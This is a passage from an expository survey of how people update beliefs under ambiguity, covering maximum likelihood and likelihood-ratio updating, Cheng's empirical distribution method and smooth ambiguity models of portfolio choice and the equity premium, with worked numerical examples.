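The test thus applies only to her account of the past. Suppose that the first ball is black, and that the number of black balls among the other four could be 1, 2 or 3, or average anything from 1 to 3. If there was one, the chance that the coin ball is black rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if there were three, it rises to 4/7. With α = 1, she concludes that there were three, since that made a black draw most likely, and so puts the chance at 4/7. Her range for the probability that the next ball is black is still 0.31 to 0.71, because the next administrator may choose a different number of black balls.

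The threshold matters more as the sample grows. The table gives the range of probabilities that the coin ball is black when 60% of the draws have been black.

| Sample | Every theory kept | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 draws, 3 black | 0.37–0.82 | 0.37–0.80 | 0.57 |
| 50 draws, 30 black | 0.005–1.00 | 0.88–0.98 | 0.95 |

If she keeps every theory, the range of her posterior probabilities widens as data accumulate. After 50 draws, 30 of them black, she can suppose that every urn had only one black ball besides the coin ball, which makes it almost certain that the coin ball is black. She can reach the opposite conclusion by supposing that every urn had three. The data are about a billion times less likely under the first theory than under the best one. This widening is the strongest argument for discarding priors that fit the data badly, because when likelihoods can vary from period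 to period, the number of far-fetched explanations grows with the sample. Re-evaluation does not remove it at once. With α = 0.001, Epstein and Schneider find that the range widens between 5 and 20 draws before it narrows.

When their model has one likelihood and each prior is certain of a single parameter value, the surviving values are those that a standard likelihood-ratio test would not reject. The test's critical value is −2 log α, from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so an α of about 0.15 corresponds to the usual 5% test. Epstein and Schneider have no axioms for this version of the model and defend it as psychologically plausible. They also leave the modeller to decide what belongs in Θ and what in L.

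### Discarding theories without changing plans

The person in Epstein and Schneider's model can drop priors without the usual risk of abandoning her plans. She uses the likelihood-ratio test about θ only to build the one-step-ahead sets P_t, one for each possible history. From these she builds a rectangular set of priors over whole sequences and updates it prior by prior, as in full Bayesian updating, so she is dynamically consistent with respect to that set. She knows at the start which theories she will reject after each history, and she plans accordingly.

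The larger set contains probability distributions over sequences of draws that none of her theories produces. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the first two balls are both black. The theory least favourable to the bet, with one other black ball in each urn, gives it a probability of 0.1. Working backwards, she values it at 0.094, because she assumes one other black ball when she judges the first draw, but three in that same urn once the draw turns out black. With three, the black draw is weaker evidence that the coin ball is black.

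Kovach points out that full Bayesian, likelihood-ratio and maximum likelihood updating all give the same result when the set of priors is rectangular. For every updated distribution, a rectangular set contains a prior that leads to it and also gives the news the highest probability of any prior in the set, so discarding priors that fit the news badly removes no updated distribution. In Epstein and Schneider's model, α therefore affects choices only through the construction of the set.

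### Rules that end with a single posterior

Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, deals with a person who has one prior over the states that matter to her and is unsure only what a signal means. Under conditional maximum likelihood, she judges the signal separately in each state, using the account that makes it most likely there:

μ(s | signal) is proportional to μ(s) · max over accounts of Pr(signal | s).

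If a witness of unknown reliability reports that a fair coin landed heads, the report has a maximum probability of 3/4 whether the coin landed heads (and the witness is reliable) or tails (and the witness is usually wrong). Because these maximum likelihoods are equal, the chance of heads stays at 1/2, without the dilation that occurs under full Bayesian updating. The order in which independent signals arrive also does not matter.

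The rule does this by combining accounts that cannot both be true, and it can produce beliefs that no account supports. In one of Tang's examples, three states are equally likely and both accounts of the signal raise the probability of the first state to 4/9, but a person who follows the rule leaves it at 1/3. Tang also shows that someone designing ambiguous messages for such a person can get arbitrarily close to their own best possible outcome, which makes the rule a poor one to recommend.

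*Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2021) separates how a person responds to evidence from how cautious she is. She has one benchmark prior and maximises expected utility, but she knows that the benchmark is partly guesswork. So she also has a set of plausible priors, which need to agree with the benchmark only on events whose probability she knows. After the news, she keeps the plausible priors that fit it best, and among their updates she adopts the one closest to the Bayesian update of her benchmark. Suppose an urn has 25 red balls and 75 that are blue, green or yellow, and her best guess is 25 of each colour. On hearing that a drawn ball is not yellow, she concludes that the urn has no yellow balls, and she splits the 75 evenly between blue and green because her benchmark gave those colours equal weight.

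Suleymanov uses the model to explain confirmation bias, the habit of reading contrary evidence as support. Suppose an investor thinks that a firm is sound with probability 0.6. An analyst gives a weak firm a negative report with probability 0.75. The investor's best guess is that this probability is 0.25 for a sound firm, but she cannot rule out any other figure. After a negative report, applying Bayes' rule to her best guess would lower her probability that the firm is sound to 1/3. Instead, she adopts the account that makes the report most likely, in which the analyst always gives sound firms negative reports, and raises her probability to 2/3. With a likelihood threshold of 0.5, she would have kept every account in which a sound firm gets a negative report with probability at least 0.25, and her probability that the firm is sound would have ranged from 1/3 to 2/3.

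## Updating so that the true process is not ruled out

A maximum likelihood updater can rule out the truth after a single draw, as the bettor did when the urn held 15 black balls. If every draw comes from the same urn, more draws correct this, because the colours she sees come to match the true mix and no other mix fits them as well. But if the chances change from one draw to the next, Cheng (2026) shows in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*, that more data can make it almost certain that she rejects the truth, and that she may do worse than if she had ignored the data.

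Cheng judges an updating rule by comparing the expected payoffs of two choices under the true distribution. The benchmark is the choice that a maxmin person makes using her original set of distributions, without the data. The revised choice is her maxmin choice after the rule has used the data to shrink the set. The rule gives an objective improvement over a class of decisions if the revised choice never has a lower expected payoff than the benchmark and sometimes has a higher one. Since she does not know which distribution is true, she wants this to hold for every distribution in her original set.

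### A film that a third of users like

A manager at a film platform has seen how some users responded to a film and must decide how to recommend it to others. She thinks that either every user has a 1/3 chance of liking it, or each user's chance is either 3/5 or 1. In the second case she cannot tell which users have which chance, because their tastes depend on what they do away from the platform. Responses are independent. A process is a list of the chances for all past and future users, so the processes she considers possible are the list of all 1/3s and every list made up of 3/5s and 1s.

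An aggressive recommendation yields 2 if the user likes the film and −1 if not, while a mild one yields 1/2 or 0. If the chance of a like is p, their expected payoffs are 3p − 1 and p/2, so the aggressive one is better when p is above 2/5. The worst case for both is p = 1/3, where the expected payoff is 0 for the aggressive recommendation and 1/6 for the mild one, so without data she recommends the film mildly.

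Suppose that each user's true chance of liking the film is 1/3, and that one user in three has liked it. For three users, one of whom liked the film, the true process gives the responses a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148. A rival process gives the user who liked the film a chance of 1 of liking it and the other two a chance of 3/5, so the same responses have a probability of 1 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.16. The rival fits 1.08 times better. After 300 users, 100 of whom liked the film, it fits 1.08^100, or about 2,200, times better. Maximum likelihood updating therefore discards the true process. The lowest chance in the revised set is 3/5, so the aggressive recommendation now looks worth at least 4/5. It actually earns 0, and the mild one would have earned 1/6.

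The rival process fits better because it is picked after the responses are seen. Her set contains a process to suit every pattern of responses, so one of them always fits well. Neyman and Scott showed in 1948 that maximum likelihood estimates can go wrong in a similar way when the number of unknowns grows with the sample. Lowering the threshold α only delays the mistake. With the same one-in-three responses, a likelihood-ratio updater rules out the true process after about 90 users if α is 0.1 and after about 270 if α is 0.001. Cheng's earlier rule, relative maximum likelihood, fails in the same way.

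A full Bayesian never rules out the true process, but she learns nothing here, as with the thousand tosses of one coin, so she always makes the benchmark choice.

A single prior may not help either. Cheng (2022), in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*, an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which a manager considers two groups of lists of users' chances of liking a film. Every chance is 0.4 or 0.5 in the low group, and 0.6 or 1 in the high group. She spreads her prior evenly over all the lists, so a bet that pays 1 if the next user likes the film is worth 0.625 to her, and she prefers it to a sure 0.55. The true chance is 0.6 for every user. Under her prior, the average chance is 0.45 in the low group and 0.8 in the high group, and an observed rate of 0.6 is more probable at 0.45 than at 0.8. She therefore becomes convinced that the low group is right and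 gives up a bet worth 0.6 for the sure 0.55. The prior is partly responsible, since it gave almost no weight to the list in which every chance is 0.6.

### When keeping the truth is enough

Cheng's first theorem says that a revised set must keep the truth if it is to improve decisions reliably. If it does not, there is some choice between a bet and a sure payoff in which the person does worse than the benchmark. The film shows how to find one. After the maximum likelihood update every remaining process puts the chance of a like at 3/5 or more, and the truth is 1/3. Offer the manager a bet that pays 1 for a like or a sure 1/2, a figure between the two. Without data she takes the 1/2. With the revised set she takes the bet, which is worth 1/3. The proof finds such a dividing payoff in general. (Strictly, the revised set need not contain the true process. It is enough that the true process's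 predictions are an average of the predictions of those it does contain, since a maxmin person makes the same choices either way.)

The second theorem describes decisions for which keeping the truth is also sufficient, provided the data narrow the set at all. Call a decision problem monotone if every option f can be written as

f = λ_f · g + c_f, with λ_f ≥ 0,

where g is a payoff common to all the options and c_f is a constant. In the film example, g pays 1 for a like and 0 otherwise. The aggressive recommendation has λ = 3 and c = −1, and the mild one has λ = 1/2 and c = 0.

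All the options in such a problem have the same worst case, the process that gives g its lowest expected value. Let this lowest value be a before the data and a′ after. The revised set is smaller, so a′ is at least a. The set also contains the true process, so the true expected value of g is at least a′. If the data change the person's choice, the new option was no better than the old one at a but is better at a′, so its value rises faster with g. It is therefore better at every value from a′ up, including the true one.

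Choosing how much to stake on one event is a monotone problem. A firm choosing what share of output to pay a worker of unknown productivity also faces a monotone problem, provided every contract must be acceptable to workers of every productivity. An investor deciding how much of one stock to buy faces a monotone problem if the price can only rise or fall by a known amount, but not if she can also sell the stock short.

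Outside this class, keeping the truth can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the manager must either include the film in the recommendations or remove it. Including it gives a payoff of 1 if a user likes it and −1 if not, while removing it gives 0 and 1. If the chance of a like is p, the expected payoffs are 2p − 1 for including and 1 − p for removing. In the original set, the worst case is −1/3 for including (at p = 1/3) and 0 for removing (at p = 1), so she removes the film. Now suppose the true chance is always 3/5. The data rule out 1/3, but future users may still have a chance of 3/5 or 1. The worst case for including rises to 1/5, while the worst case for removing stays at 0, so she includes the film. Her expected payoff under the truth is then 1/5, when removing the film would have given 2/5, even though everything she concluded from the data was correct.

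Cheng proves that this can happen with any two options that do not fit the monotone pattern, if each is better under some process and assuming that their payoffs depend on finitely many future outcomes. For any such pair, there is an original set, a true process and a revision that keeps the true process such that the revised choice is worse than the original one. A revision that improves every possible decision must shrink the whole original set towards the true process in equal proportion, which requires already knowing that process.

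A weaker guarantee holds for all decisions. If the revised set keeps the truth, the revised choice earns at least the benchmark's worst-case payoff. In the include-or-remove problem, that worst-case payoff is 0, and she earns 1/5. She would therefore never accept a sure payment equal to the benchmark's worst case in place of the chance to see the data. Maximum likelihood does not provide even this guarantee. In the original film example, the benchmark guaranteed 1/6, and the updater earned 0.

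The impossibility result also depends on her choosing by maxmin from the revised set. She could instead stay with the benchmark unless another option is better under every process that remains. Switching can then never make her worse off, as long as the true process is among them. But when the film is a hit, she would keep removing it and earn nothing from users who are certain to like it.

### Matching the average

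To keep the truth, Cheng proposes what the 2026 version calls the empirical distribution method and the 2022 version calls average-then-update. It keeps a process if the average of its chances over the sample is close to the frequency in the data. If P_1, …, P_N are the chances that a process gives to the N users in the sample, and F is the share who liked the film, the process stays when

| (P_1 + … + P_N) / N − F | < ε,

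where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. With more than two possible outcomes, the condition applies to each.

The method relies on Kolmogorov's law of large numbers, which does not require every draw to have the same chance. It requires the draws to be independent and the sum of σ_i²/i² to be finite, where σ_i² is the variance of draw i. A like-or-dislike response has a variance of at most 1/4, so the sum is at most π²/24. The gap between the frequency and the average of the true chances therefore shrinks to zero with probability one, so for any ε the truth passes the test in every large enough sample. The same argument works for weakly dependent responses, since laws of large numbers exist for those too.

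In the film example, the rival that fitted so well gave a third of users a chance of 1 of liking the film and the rest a chance of 3/5. These chances average 0.73, but only 0.33 of the users liked the film, so the method drops this rival along with every other list of 3/5s and 1s. The manager keeps the chance of 1/3 and recommends the film mildly. If the users had chances of 3/5 and 1, the frequency would settle at 3/5 or above, and she would drop 1/3 and rightly recommend the film aggressively.

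The method uses only totals, so it leaves out any information in the pattern of responses. If the manager knows that odd-numbered and even-numbered users differ, she can apply the method to each group separately and rule out more processes. Cheng regards such refinements as something to work out for particular cases.

In a finite sample, any method that discards processes could discard the true one, because almost any process can produce almost any data by luck. Cheng therefore requires the set of remaining processes to include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and proposes the augmented i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test. The person calculates an ordinary confidence interval as if the chance were the same on every draw, then keeps every process whose average chance lies in that interval, even if its chance varies across draws.

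An interval that wrongly assumes equal chances still works because unequal chances make the total less variable. Two users with chances of 0.6 and 1 have a combined variance of 0.24, while two users who both have the average chance of 0.8 have a combined variance of 0.32. The ordinary interval is thus at least as wide as it needs to be. Statisticians already knew this for draws with two outcomes, and Cheng extends the result to any finite number of outcomes. The probability holds in large samples, and because the test is simple, it keeps some false processes that a sharper test would reject.

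### Learning about a coin that is partly new each time

A model from the statistician Peter Walley shows how much the rules differ when data are plentiful. In period i an event happens with probability

(1 − δ)θ + δψ_i.

The parameter θ is the same in every period, so the person can learn about it. The nuisance parameter ψ_i may be anything from 0 to 1 and may change each period, and δ is its known weight. Epstein and Schneider describe stock returns in a similar way, and the ranges below affect when their investor buys. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the event has happened in 60% of a very long run of periods.

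Under maximum likelihood, the person explains each period with the ψ_i that suits it best, 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not. The likelihood per period is then

(0.9θ + 0.1)^0.6 × (1 − 0.9θ)^0.4,

which is highest when 0.9θ = 0.56. She becomes certain that θ is 0.62, and since the next ψ can be anything, her range for the next period is 0.56 to 0.66. Under the empirical distribution method, 0.9θ plus 0.1 times the average ψ has to equal 0.6. The average ψ could be anything from 0 to 1, so 0.9θ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and the next-period range is 0.5 to 0.7. A full Bayesian for whom each process is a separate prior still has the range of 0 to 1 with which she began.

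| Rule | Values of θ kept | Range for the next period |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian updating | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Maximum likelihood updating | 0.62 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Empirical distribution method | 0.56–0.67 | 0.50–0.70 |
| Augmented i.i.d. test at 95%, 1,000 periods | 0.52–0.70 | 0.47–0.73 |
| Augmented i.i.d. test at 95%, 100 periods | 0.45–0.77 | 0.40–0.79 |

The maximum likelihood range can exclude the true value. Suppose the true θ is 0.556 and ψ has been 1 in every period so far, which also produces a frequency of 0.6. If ψ is 0 next time, the chance of the event is 0.5. Given a choice between a sure 0.55 and a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, the maximum likelihood updater takes the bet because she thinks it is worth at least 0.56. An updater using either of the other two rules takes the sure payoff.

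This failure occurs only if ψ is at one extreme throughout the sample and at the other as soon as she has to decide, which would be an odd coincidence. Someone who finds that too unlikely to worry about may prefer the narrower range. Cheng would reply that samples do differ systematically from the people a decision affects. The 2022 paper cites clinical trials, whose volunteers respond to medical or financial incentives and may not resemble later patients. If they don't, ψ changes exactly when the decision is made.

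### Objections

Cheng's guarantees assume that the true process is in the original set. If 45% of users really like the film, no process in the manager's set has an average near 0.45, and with a small ε the method rules out every process in the set. Maximum likelihood would return an answer, though not necessarily a useful one. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) studies people who hold a single belief over models that are all wrong. It finds that someone who moves only part of the way from her old belief to the Bayesian one can learn better than a strict Bayesian, and that she still learns the truth if one of her models is right. Cheng's theorems give no comparable result for sets, so they are most useful to someone who starts with a broad set.

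The guarantees also depend on maxmin. Cheng gives an example with minimax regret, under which a person chooses the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. She can take a sure 2/3 or a bet that pays 1 with an unknown chance. If she bets and loses, her regret is 2/3. If she takes the sure payoff and the bet would have won, her regret is 1/3. When the chance could be anything, she takes the sure payoff. When she learns, correctly, that the chance is at least 3/5, her largest expected regret from betting falls to 2/5 × 2/3 = 4/15, which is below 1/3, so she bets. If the chance is exactly 3/5, she has given up a sure 2/3 for an expected 3/5, whereas under maxmin she would have kept the sure payoff.

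Cheng's criterion also does not test for dynamic consistency, from which Hanany and Klibanoff derive their rules. This makes little difference in the original film example, since a manager planning ahead would also decide to recommend the film mildly if a third of users liked it. But the two tests give different results when she can only include or remove the film. Before seeing any data, a plan to include the film if at least 3/5 of users like it, and otherwise to remove it, guarantees her about 1/5, while removing it regardless guarantees 0. She would choose the plan and later carry it out. Cheng's criterion still counts this as a failure if the truth is a constant 3/5. The updating seems hard to blame for that, since she took the risk knowingly and none of the data were false.

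The tolerance ε is also arbitrary. Any positive value works eventually, but the theorem doesn't establish how soon. If the manager has seen 25 users and sets ε at 0.01, she will always drop a true 1/3, because 8 likes out of 25 make 0.32 and 9 make 0.36. If she sets it at 0.3, she keeps 1/3 even when exactly 3/5 of users like the film, and learns nothing. The augmented i.i.d. test improves on this by tying the tolerance to the sample size, but the 95% is a convention, like α in the likelihood-ratio rule.

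### Ranking rules by their worst case

Another way to compare updating rules is by their worst-case performance, judged before any data arrive. *Efficient Learning from Ambiguous Information*, the abstract of a talk by Iijima, uses this measure. (Ishii lists the underlying working paper, written with Mira Frick and Iijima, as *Efficient Learning from Ambiguously Generated Data*.) In the model, a maxmin person sees many signals about an unknown state of the world, without knowing exactly how the state produces them, and then makes a choice. The learning efficiency of her updating rule is her expected payoff under the least favourable way of producing signals. Rules with higher learning efficiency also involve less dynamic inconsistency.

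If the signals all come from one fixed source, maximum likelihood is the most efficient updating rule and, in a sense, the only one that is. Full Bayesian updating is almost always inefficient, sometimes severely, because keeping every prior can slow learning. Suppose an investor thinks a firm is equally likely to be sound or weak and asks 100 analysts, all of the same type. Sober analysts recommend a sound firm with probability 0.6, and keen analysts do so with probability 0.75. Both types recommend a weak firm with probability 0.4. Sixty of the analysts recommend the firm. This is the number expected from sober analysts if the firm is sound, so a maximum likelihood updater concludes that they are sober and that the odds in favour of the firm are about 3,300 to 1. A full Bayesian also keeps the possibility that they are keen. In that case a sound firm should have received about 75 recommendations,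 and the odds are only about 15 to 1. She needs roughly three times as many analysts to become as confident.

If the source can change from signal to signal, the most efficient rule is a maximum likelihood rule that wrongly treats it as fixed. This fits fairly well with Cheng's result, despite appearing to contradict it. Ordinary maximum likelihood fails in the film example because it can explain each response separately, which is impossible if the chances are assumed constant. A manager who considered only constant chances when looking back would correctly settle on 1/3. In Walley's model, someone who treats ψ as constant in the past finds that a chance of 0.6 fits best. Every θ between 0.56 and 0.67 can produce it, so if she then allows ψ to change again, her next-period range is 0.5 to 0.7, as under Cheng's method. The criteria still differ, because a rule can have the best worst case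 and yet earn less than the benchmark under some process, as the plan to include the film did.

The ranking also depends on how bad the worst case may be. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) notes that Frick, Iijima and Ishii assume signals whose precision stays above some minimum, so that the person eventually learns the state. The paper drops that assumption and has her choose in advance the rule that minimises her worst-case regret relative to someone who knows the precision. The most damaging precision depends on the sample size n, with each signal right with a probability of about 1/2 + c/√n for some constant c. The number of correct signals then exceeds n/2 by about c√n, while chance alone moves it by about √n/2, so in this worst case she learns no more from a million signals than from a thousand, and her regret never disappears. If the precision is in fact fixed, she does learn the truth,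 but much more slowly than someone who knows the precision, and in large samples she almost always draws a weaker conclusion from the data than she should.

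## Smooth ambiguity: one Bayesian posterior with separate caution

Someone who can put weights on the processes she thinks possible never has to decide which of them to discard, because Bayes' rule shifts weight away from those that predict badly. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji built a model of caution around such weights in 2005 and extended it to many periods in 2009. In the smooth ambiguity model, a person has one probability distribution μ over the possible processes θ, and she values a bet f at

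V(f) = Σ μ(θ) · φ(E_θ[u(f)]).

E_θ[u(f)] is the bet's expected utility if θ is the true process, and the increasing function φ captures her attitude to not knowing θ. If φ is linear, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, she dislikes bets whose expected utility varies across processes.

Suppose the bettor with the urn of 90 balls thinks that the sixty unknown balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability, and let φ be the square root. Red wins with a chance of 1/3 in either case. Black wins with a chance of 0 or 2/3, which she values the same as a known chance of 1/6. Red-or-yellow wins with a chance of 1/3 or 1, which she values the same as a known chance of 0.62, and Black-or-yellow wins with a chance of 2/3 in either case. With a single prior, she therefore makes the usual Ellsberg choices, preferring Red to Black and Black-or-yellow to Red-or-yellow.

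### Bayes' rule and broken plans

After learning that the ball is not yellow, the bettor's weights are three to one in favour of the urn without yellow balls. Red now has a chance of 1/3 or 1 and is worth 0.47, while black has a chance of 2/3 or 0 and is worth 0.375, so she bets on red. But if yellow paid $100, her best plan beforehand was to bet on black, so she breaks that plan for the same reason the full Bayesian did.

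The 2009 version gets rid of the conflict by working backwards from the end. The value of a plan at time t is

V_t = u(c_t) + β · φ⁻¹( Σ μ_t(θ) · φ(E_θ[V_{t+1}]) ),

where μ_t is the Bayesian posterior. In the two-stage bet, planning on red is now worth 0.63 and planning on black 0.56, so she plans on red and sticks to it. She pays the same price as with a rectangular set, since she values at 0.56 a bet that she knows will win two times in three. Christensen (2018), in *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness*, showed that backward-looking sums of this kind can have no solution or two when consumption growth is unbounded, and proved that the recursion has exactly one solution if the tails of its distribution are thin enough.

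News can still do harm under smooth ambiguity. Suppose the witness to the fair coin toss is right either a quarter or three quarters of the time, with equal probability. Whatever the witness reports, the value of a ticket on heads falls from 0.5 to 0.47. This is a smaller fall than under full Bayesian updating, where the value dropped to 0.25, but the ticket holder would still pay a little not to hear the report.

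### A posterior tilted towards bad news

A small change to her plan changes its value by the sum over θ of μ(θ) · φ′(E_θ[u]) times the change in expected utility under θ. She therefore judges small changes as a Bayesian would, but with weights proportional to μ(θ) · φ′(E_θ[u]) instead of μ(θ). Since φ′ is larger where expected utility is low, she puts more weight on the processes under which her plan does badly. For example, if φ is the square root and two processes are equally likely, her plan might give expected utility of 1 under the good process and 0.64 under the bad one. The bad process then gets a weight of 0.56 instead of 0.5.

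Bäuerle and Mahayni (2023), in *Optimal Investment in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, proved a stronger version for an investor who does not know the drift (average rate of return) of stocks. She learns about it from prices and cares about her wealth at the end of a fixed period. Her best strategy is exactly that of an ambiguity-neutral investor who starts from a different prior and applies Bayes' rule. If she is averse to ambiguity, that prior puts more weight on low drifts.

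Robert Merton showed in 1969 that an investor who knows the drift does best to hold a constant share of her wealth in stocks, equal to the drift (in excess of the safe rate) divided by the product of her risk aversion and the variance of returns. In Bäuerle and Mahayni's main numerical example, the drift is 3% or 9% a year with equal probability, and volatility is 15%. With a risk aversion of 4, the best share is 33% for the low drift and 100% for the high one. The table shows the best share for an investor who must choose it at the start and keep it fixed. Ambiguity aversion is on the same scale as risk aversion, so a value of 4 here means she is neutral to ambiguity.

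| Horizon | Share in stocks, ambiguity neutral | Share in stocks, ambiguity aversion of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 67% | 67% |
| 1 year | 65% | 61% |
| 10 years | 52% | 40% |
| 50 years | 36% | 33% |

Ambiguity aversion matters most at middle horizons. Over a few weeks the two drifts hardly differ in their effect on wealth. Over fifty years, risk aversion alone makes the investor plan for the low drift, because she dreads ending up with a large bet on stocks in a poor half-century, and ambiguity aversion has little left to add. Bäuerle and Mahayni find the same pattern for an investor who learns, and attribute the fading at long horizons to the time she has to learn the drift. That can't be the whole explanation, because the investor in the table never learns anything. (Investors less risk averse than someone with logarithmic utility do the opposite at long horizons and plan for the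 high drift.)

Learning changes the starting share only a little. At middle horizons, an ambiguity-neutral investor who can learn begins slightly more cautiously than one who cannot, and their shares then diverge as prices come in. Learning from prices is slow. After ten years, the price history still makes the wrong one of the two drifts look more likely about one time in four.

### When tomorrow's investor disagrees

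Bäuerle and Mahayni's strategy is the best plan as judged at the start. The substitute prior depends on the horizon, and the adjustment disappears as the horizon shrinks to zero. An investor who redid the calculation near the end would therefore use almost her plain posterior, while her original plan would have her still updating a pessimistic prior. Like the bettor with the yellow prize, she would want to depart from her original plan.

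Guan, Liang and Xia (2023), in *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection for Smooth Ambiguity Preferences*, keep the original one-shot objective and look for an equilibrium strategy. At each moment, the investor takes her later behaviour as given and cannot gain by departing from the strategy for a short while. Her stock holding then has three parts. The first is the myopic demand, the amount she would hold if she took her current estimate of the drift as certain. The second hedges against not knowing the drift, and the third hedges against future movements in her estimate.

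They estimate the prior from the S&P 500 index between 2017 and 2021, which gives an average drift of 17.2% with a standard deviation of 12.1%, and a volatility of 19.2%. The investor has a two-year horizon and exponential utility, so her best holding is an amount of money that doesn't depend on her wealth. Their parameter for ambiguity attitude is 1 for a neutral investor and higher for an averse one. From their formulas, a neutral investor starts with 56% of the myopic amount and one with a parameter of 2 starts with about 37%. As the parameter grows without limit, the holding falls toward zero but never changes sign. The neutral investor is a plain Bayesian, and she holds far less than the myopic amount because she is unsure of the drift. Comparing an ambiguity-averse investor with the myopic amount would therefore overstate the effect of ambiguity aversion.

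Bäuerle and MacKay (2026), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty more directly. The variance of final wealth splits into a part from market movements when the drift is known and a part from not knowing the drift. The investor maximises

E[X] + α · E[Var(X | drift)] + β · Var(E[X | drift]),

where X is final wealth and both weights are negative. If α = β, she is an ordinary mean-variance investor who learns by Bayes' rule. If β is further below zero, she is also averse to ambiguity. Her best strategy is the ordinary one plus an ambiguity hedge. With one stock, the hedge always lowers her holding as long as a higher drift means higher expected final wealth, which was true in all their numerical examples.

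Ambiguity aversion has to be strong to make much difference in those examples. Over three months, with a drift of 3% or 9%, a volatility of 20% and initial wealth of 1, setting β at 50 times α lowers the holding of stocks by about 0.15 and the variance of final wealth from 0.0056 to 0.0035. Changing α from −1 to −2, with β at −5, lowers the variance further, to 0.0014. Ambiguity has little effect because not knowing the drift adds a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points to the three-month return, against 10 points from ordinary volatility, and so accounts for only about 0.6% of the variance. This result depends on the short horizon and narrow prior, so it does not show that ambiguity is unimportant to investors in general.

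### Hidden growth regimes and the equity premium

Stocks have historically earned much more than safe assets, and a standard model explains this only if people are implausibly averse to risk. In 2012 Ju and Miao offered an explanation with smooth ambiguity. In their model, the economy switches between regimes of high and low average consumption growth, and nobody observes the current regime. People know the two averages and the probabilities of switching, and they use Bayes' rule to infer the regime from realised growth. Because the regime keeps changing, their uncertainty about it never goes away permanently.

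Ju and Miao use the recursive form, with separate parameters for risk aversion γ, ambiguity aversion η and the willingness to shift consumption over time. People price assets as if the odds of the low regime were

Bayesian odds × (R_h / R_l)^(η − γ),

where R_h and R_l are the sure lifetime values that they would consider as good as facing the high or the low regime next. If η = γ, the prices are those of plain Bayesian learning.

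As an example, suppose average growth is 2% in the high regime and −4% in the low one, with a standard deviation of 3% in each. The high regime continues into the next year with probability 0.98 and the low one with probability 0.5. Let R_l be 10% below R_h, γ be 2 and η be 9, close to the 8.864 that Ju and Miao chose.

| History | Bayesian probability of low growth next year | Tilted probability | Expected growth, Bayesian | Expected growth, tilted |
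|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many years at 2% | 2% | 4% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Then one year at −4% | 9% | 17% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Then a second year at −4% | 22% | 37% | 0.7% | −0.2% |

The gap between the two forecasts grows after bad news. If dividends move three times as much as consumption, a claim to only next year's dividend earns an extra expected return of about 0.4% after the good years, 1.4% after the first bad year and 2.7% after the second. Plain Bayesian learning gives none of this extra return. A stock is a claim to all future dividends, so its price also moves with people's beliefs about the regime. Ju and Miao reported that their calibrated model matches the average and volatility of the equity premium, and the average safe interest rate.

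Choosing a parameter to match a few averages is a weak test of a model. In *Does Smooth Ambiguity Matter for Asset Pricing?*, Gallant, Jahan-Parvar and Liu (2018) instead estimated the parameters from annual US data for 1941 to 2015 on stock returns, interest rates, consumption and dividends. They compared three models with smooth ambiguity to three without. The first ambiguity model is Ju and Miao's, the second also lets the volatility of growth change, and the third replaces the regimes with a slowly moving, unobserved component of growth, as in the "long-run risk" models that many economists favour.

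The estimates of ambiguity aversion average about 7 in Ju and Miao's model, about 10 with changing volatility and about 23 in the long-run risk version. Estimated risk aversion is between 0.8 and 5 in all three, compared with 8.4 in the long-run risk model without ambiguity, so ambiguity aversion replaces much of the risk aversion otherwise needed. On a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, the two ambiguity models with changing volatility score better than both the long-run risk model and plain Bayesian learning about regimes with changing volatility. Ju and Miao's original model scores worse than the long-run risk model, although it matches the equity premium well.

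The ranking is better evidence than the size of the estimates, because Gallant and colleagues required η to exceed γ, which ruled out an ambiguity-neutral estimate within those three models. But the ranking is based on one criterion. They had tried to calculate the probability of each model directly, but the order depended on which unlikely parameter values they left out.

The estimated low-growth regime is also a worry because it is worse than anything in postwar experience and the economy hardly ever enters it. Gallant and colleagues compare this to a "peso problem", in which prices reflect a disaster that seldom appears in the data. Ambiguity aversion magnifies people's fear of that regime, and the model assumes they know exactly how bad it would be, even though the data contain little information about this.

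### The price of a single prior

After ten heads in a row, a person who began with equal weights on the 40% and 60% coins gives the 60% coin a weight of 0.98. With φ as the square root, she values a bet on heads on the next toss at 0.60. The evidence affects her valuation less as ambiguity aversion grows. With φ(x) = −1/x^10 the bet is worth 0.56, and with φ(x) = −1/x^50 it is worth 0.43. In the limit she values every bet by its worst case among the processes with positive weight, as in maxmin with every prior kept, so the ten heads do not change her valuations. A modeller who sets ambiguity aversion very high to fit a large equity premium therefore also makes valuations respond slowly to evidence.

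The main objection is that the weights may be hard to choose. Ellsberg's bettor was uneasy because she could not settle on one distribution for the colours, and settling on one for the possible urns, as the smooth model requires, may be no easier. Applied work has the same difficulty. Bäuerle and Mahayni point out that an investor must estimate a suitable prior for the drift before she can use their strategy, although drifts are notoriously hard to estimate, and that she learns slowly if her prior is badly wrong. If the true drift is 6% and her prior allows only 3% and 9%, no amount of data will lead her to conclude that it is 6%.

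A concave φ does not protect a decision maker from a bad prior, because it makes her cautious only about processes to which she still gives weight. Cheng's film manager gave up a good bet for a sure 0.55 because of her single even prior. If she were also averse to ambiguity, she would value the bet at no more than 0.45 and make the same mistake.

Defenders of the model can reply that the modeler also has to choose the set of priors, and that without weights a far-fetched process counts as much as a likely one. This reply is fair against maxmin with a wide set. It is weaker against rules that use the data to narrow the set, since these also respond to how well each process fits and need no initial weights.

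## Whether ambiguity disappears as data accumulate

If someone is unsure about an urn only because she has seen few draws from it, more draws remove the ambiguity under both full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating. This requires that every draw comes from the same urn and that her priors meet a mild condition. If the draws may come from different urns, some ambiguity can last forever, and how much lasts depends on the updating rule.

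### Repeated draws from one urn

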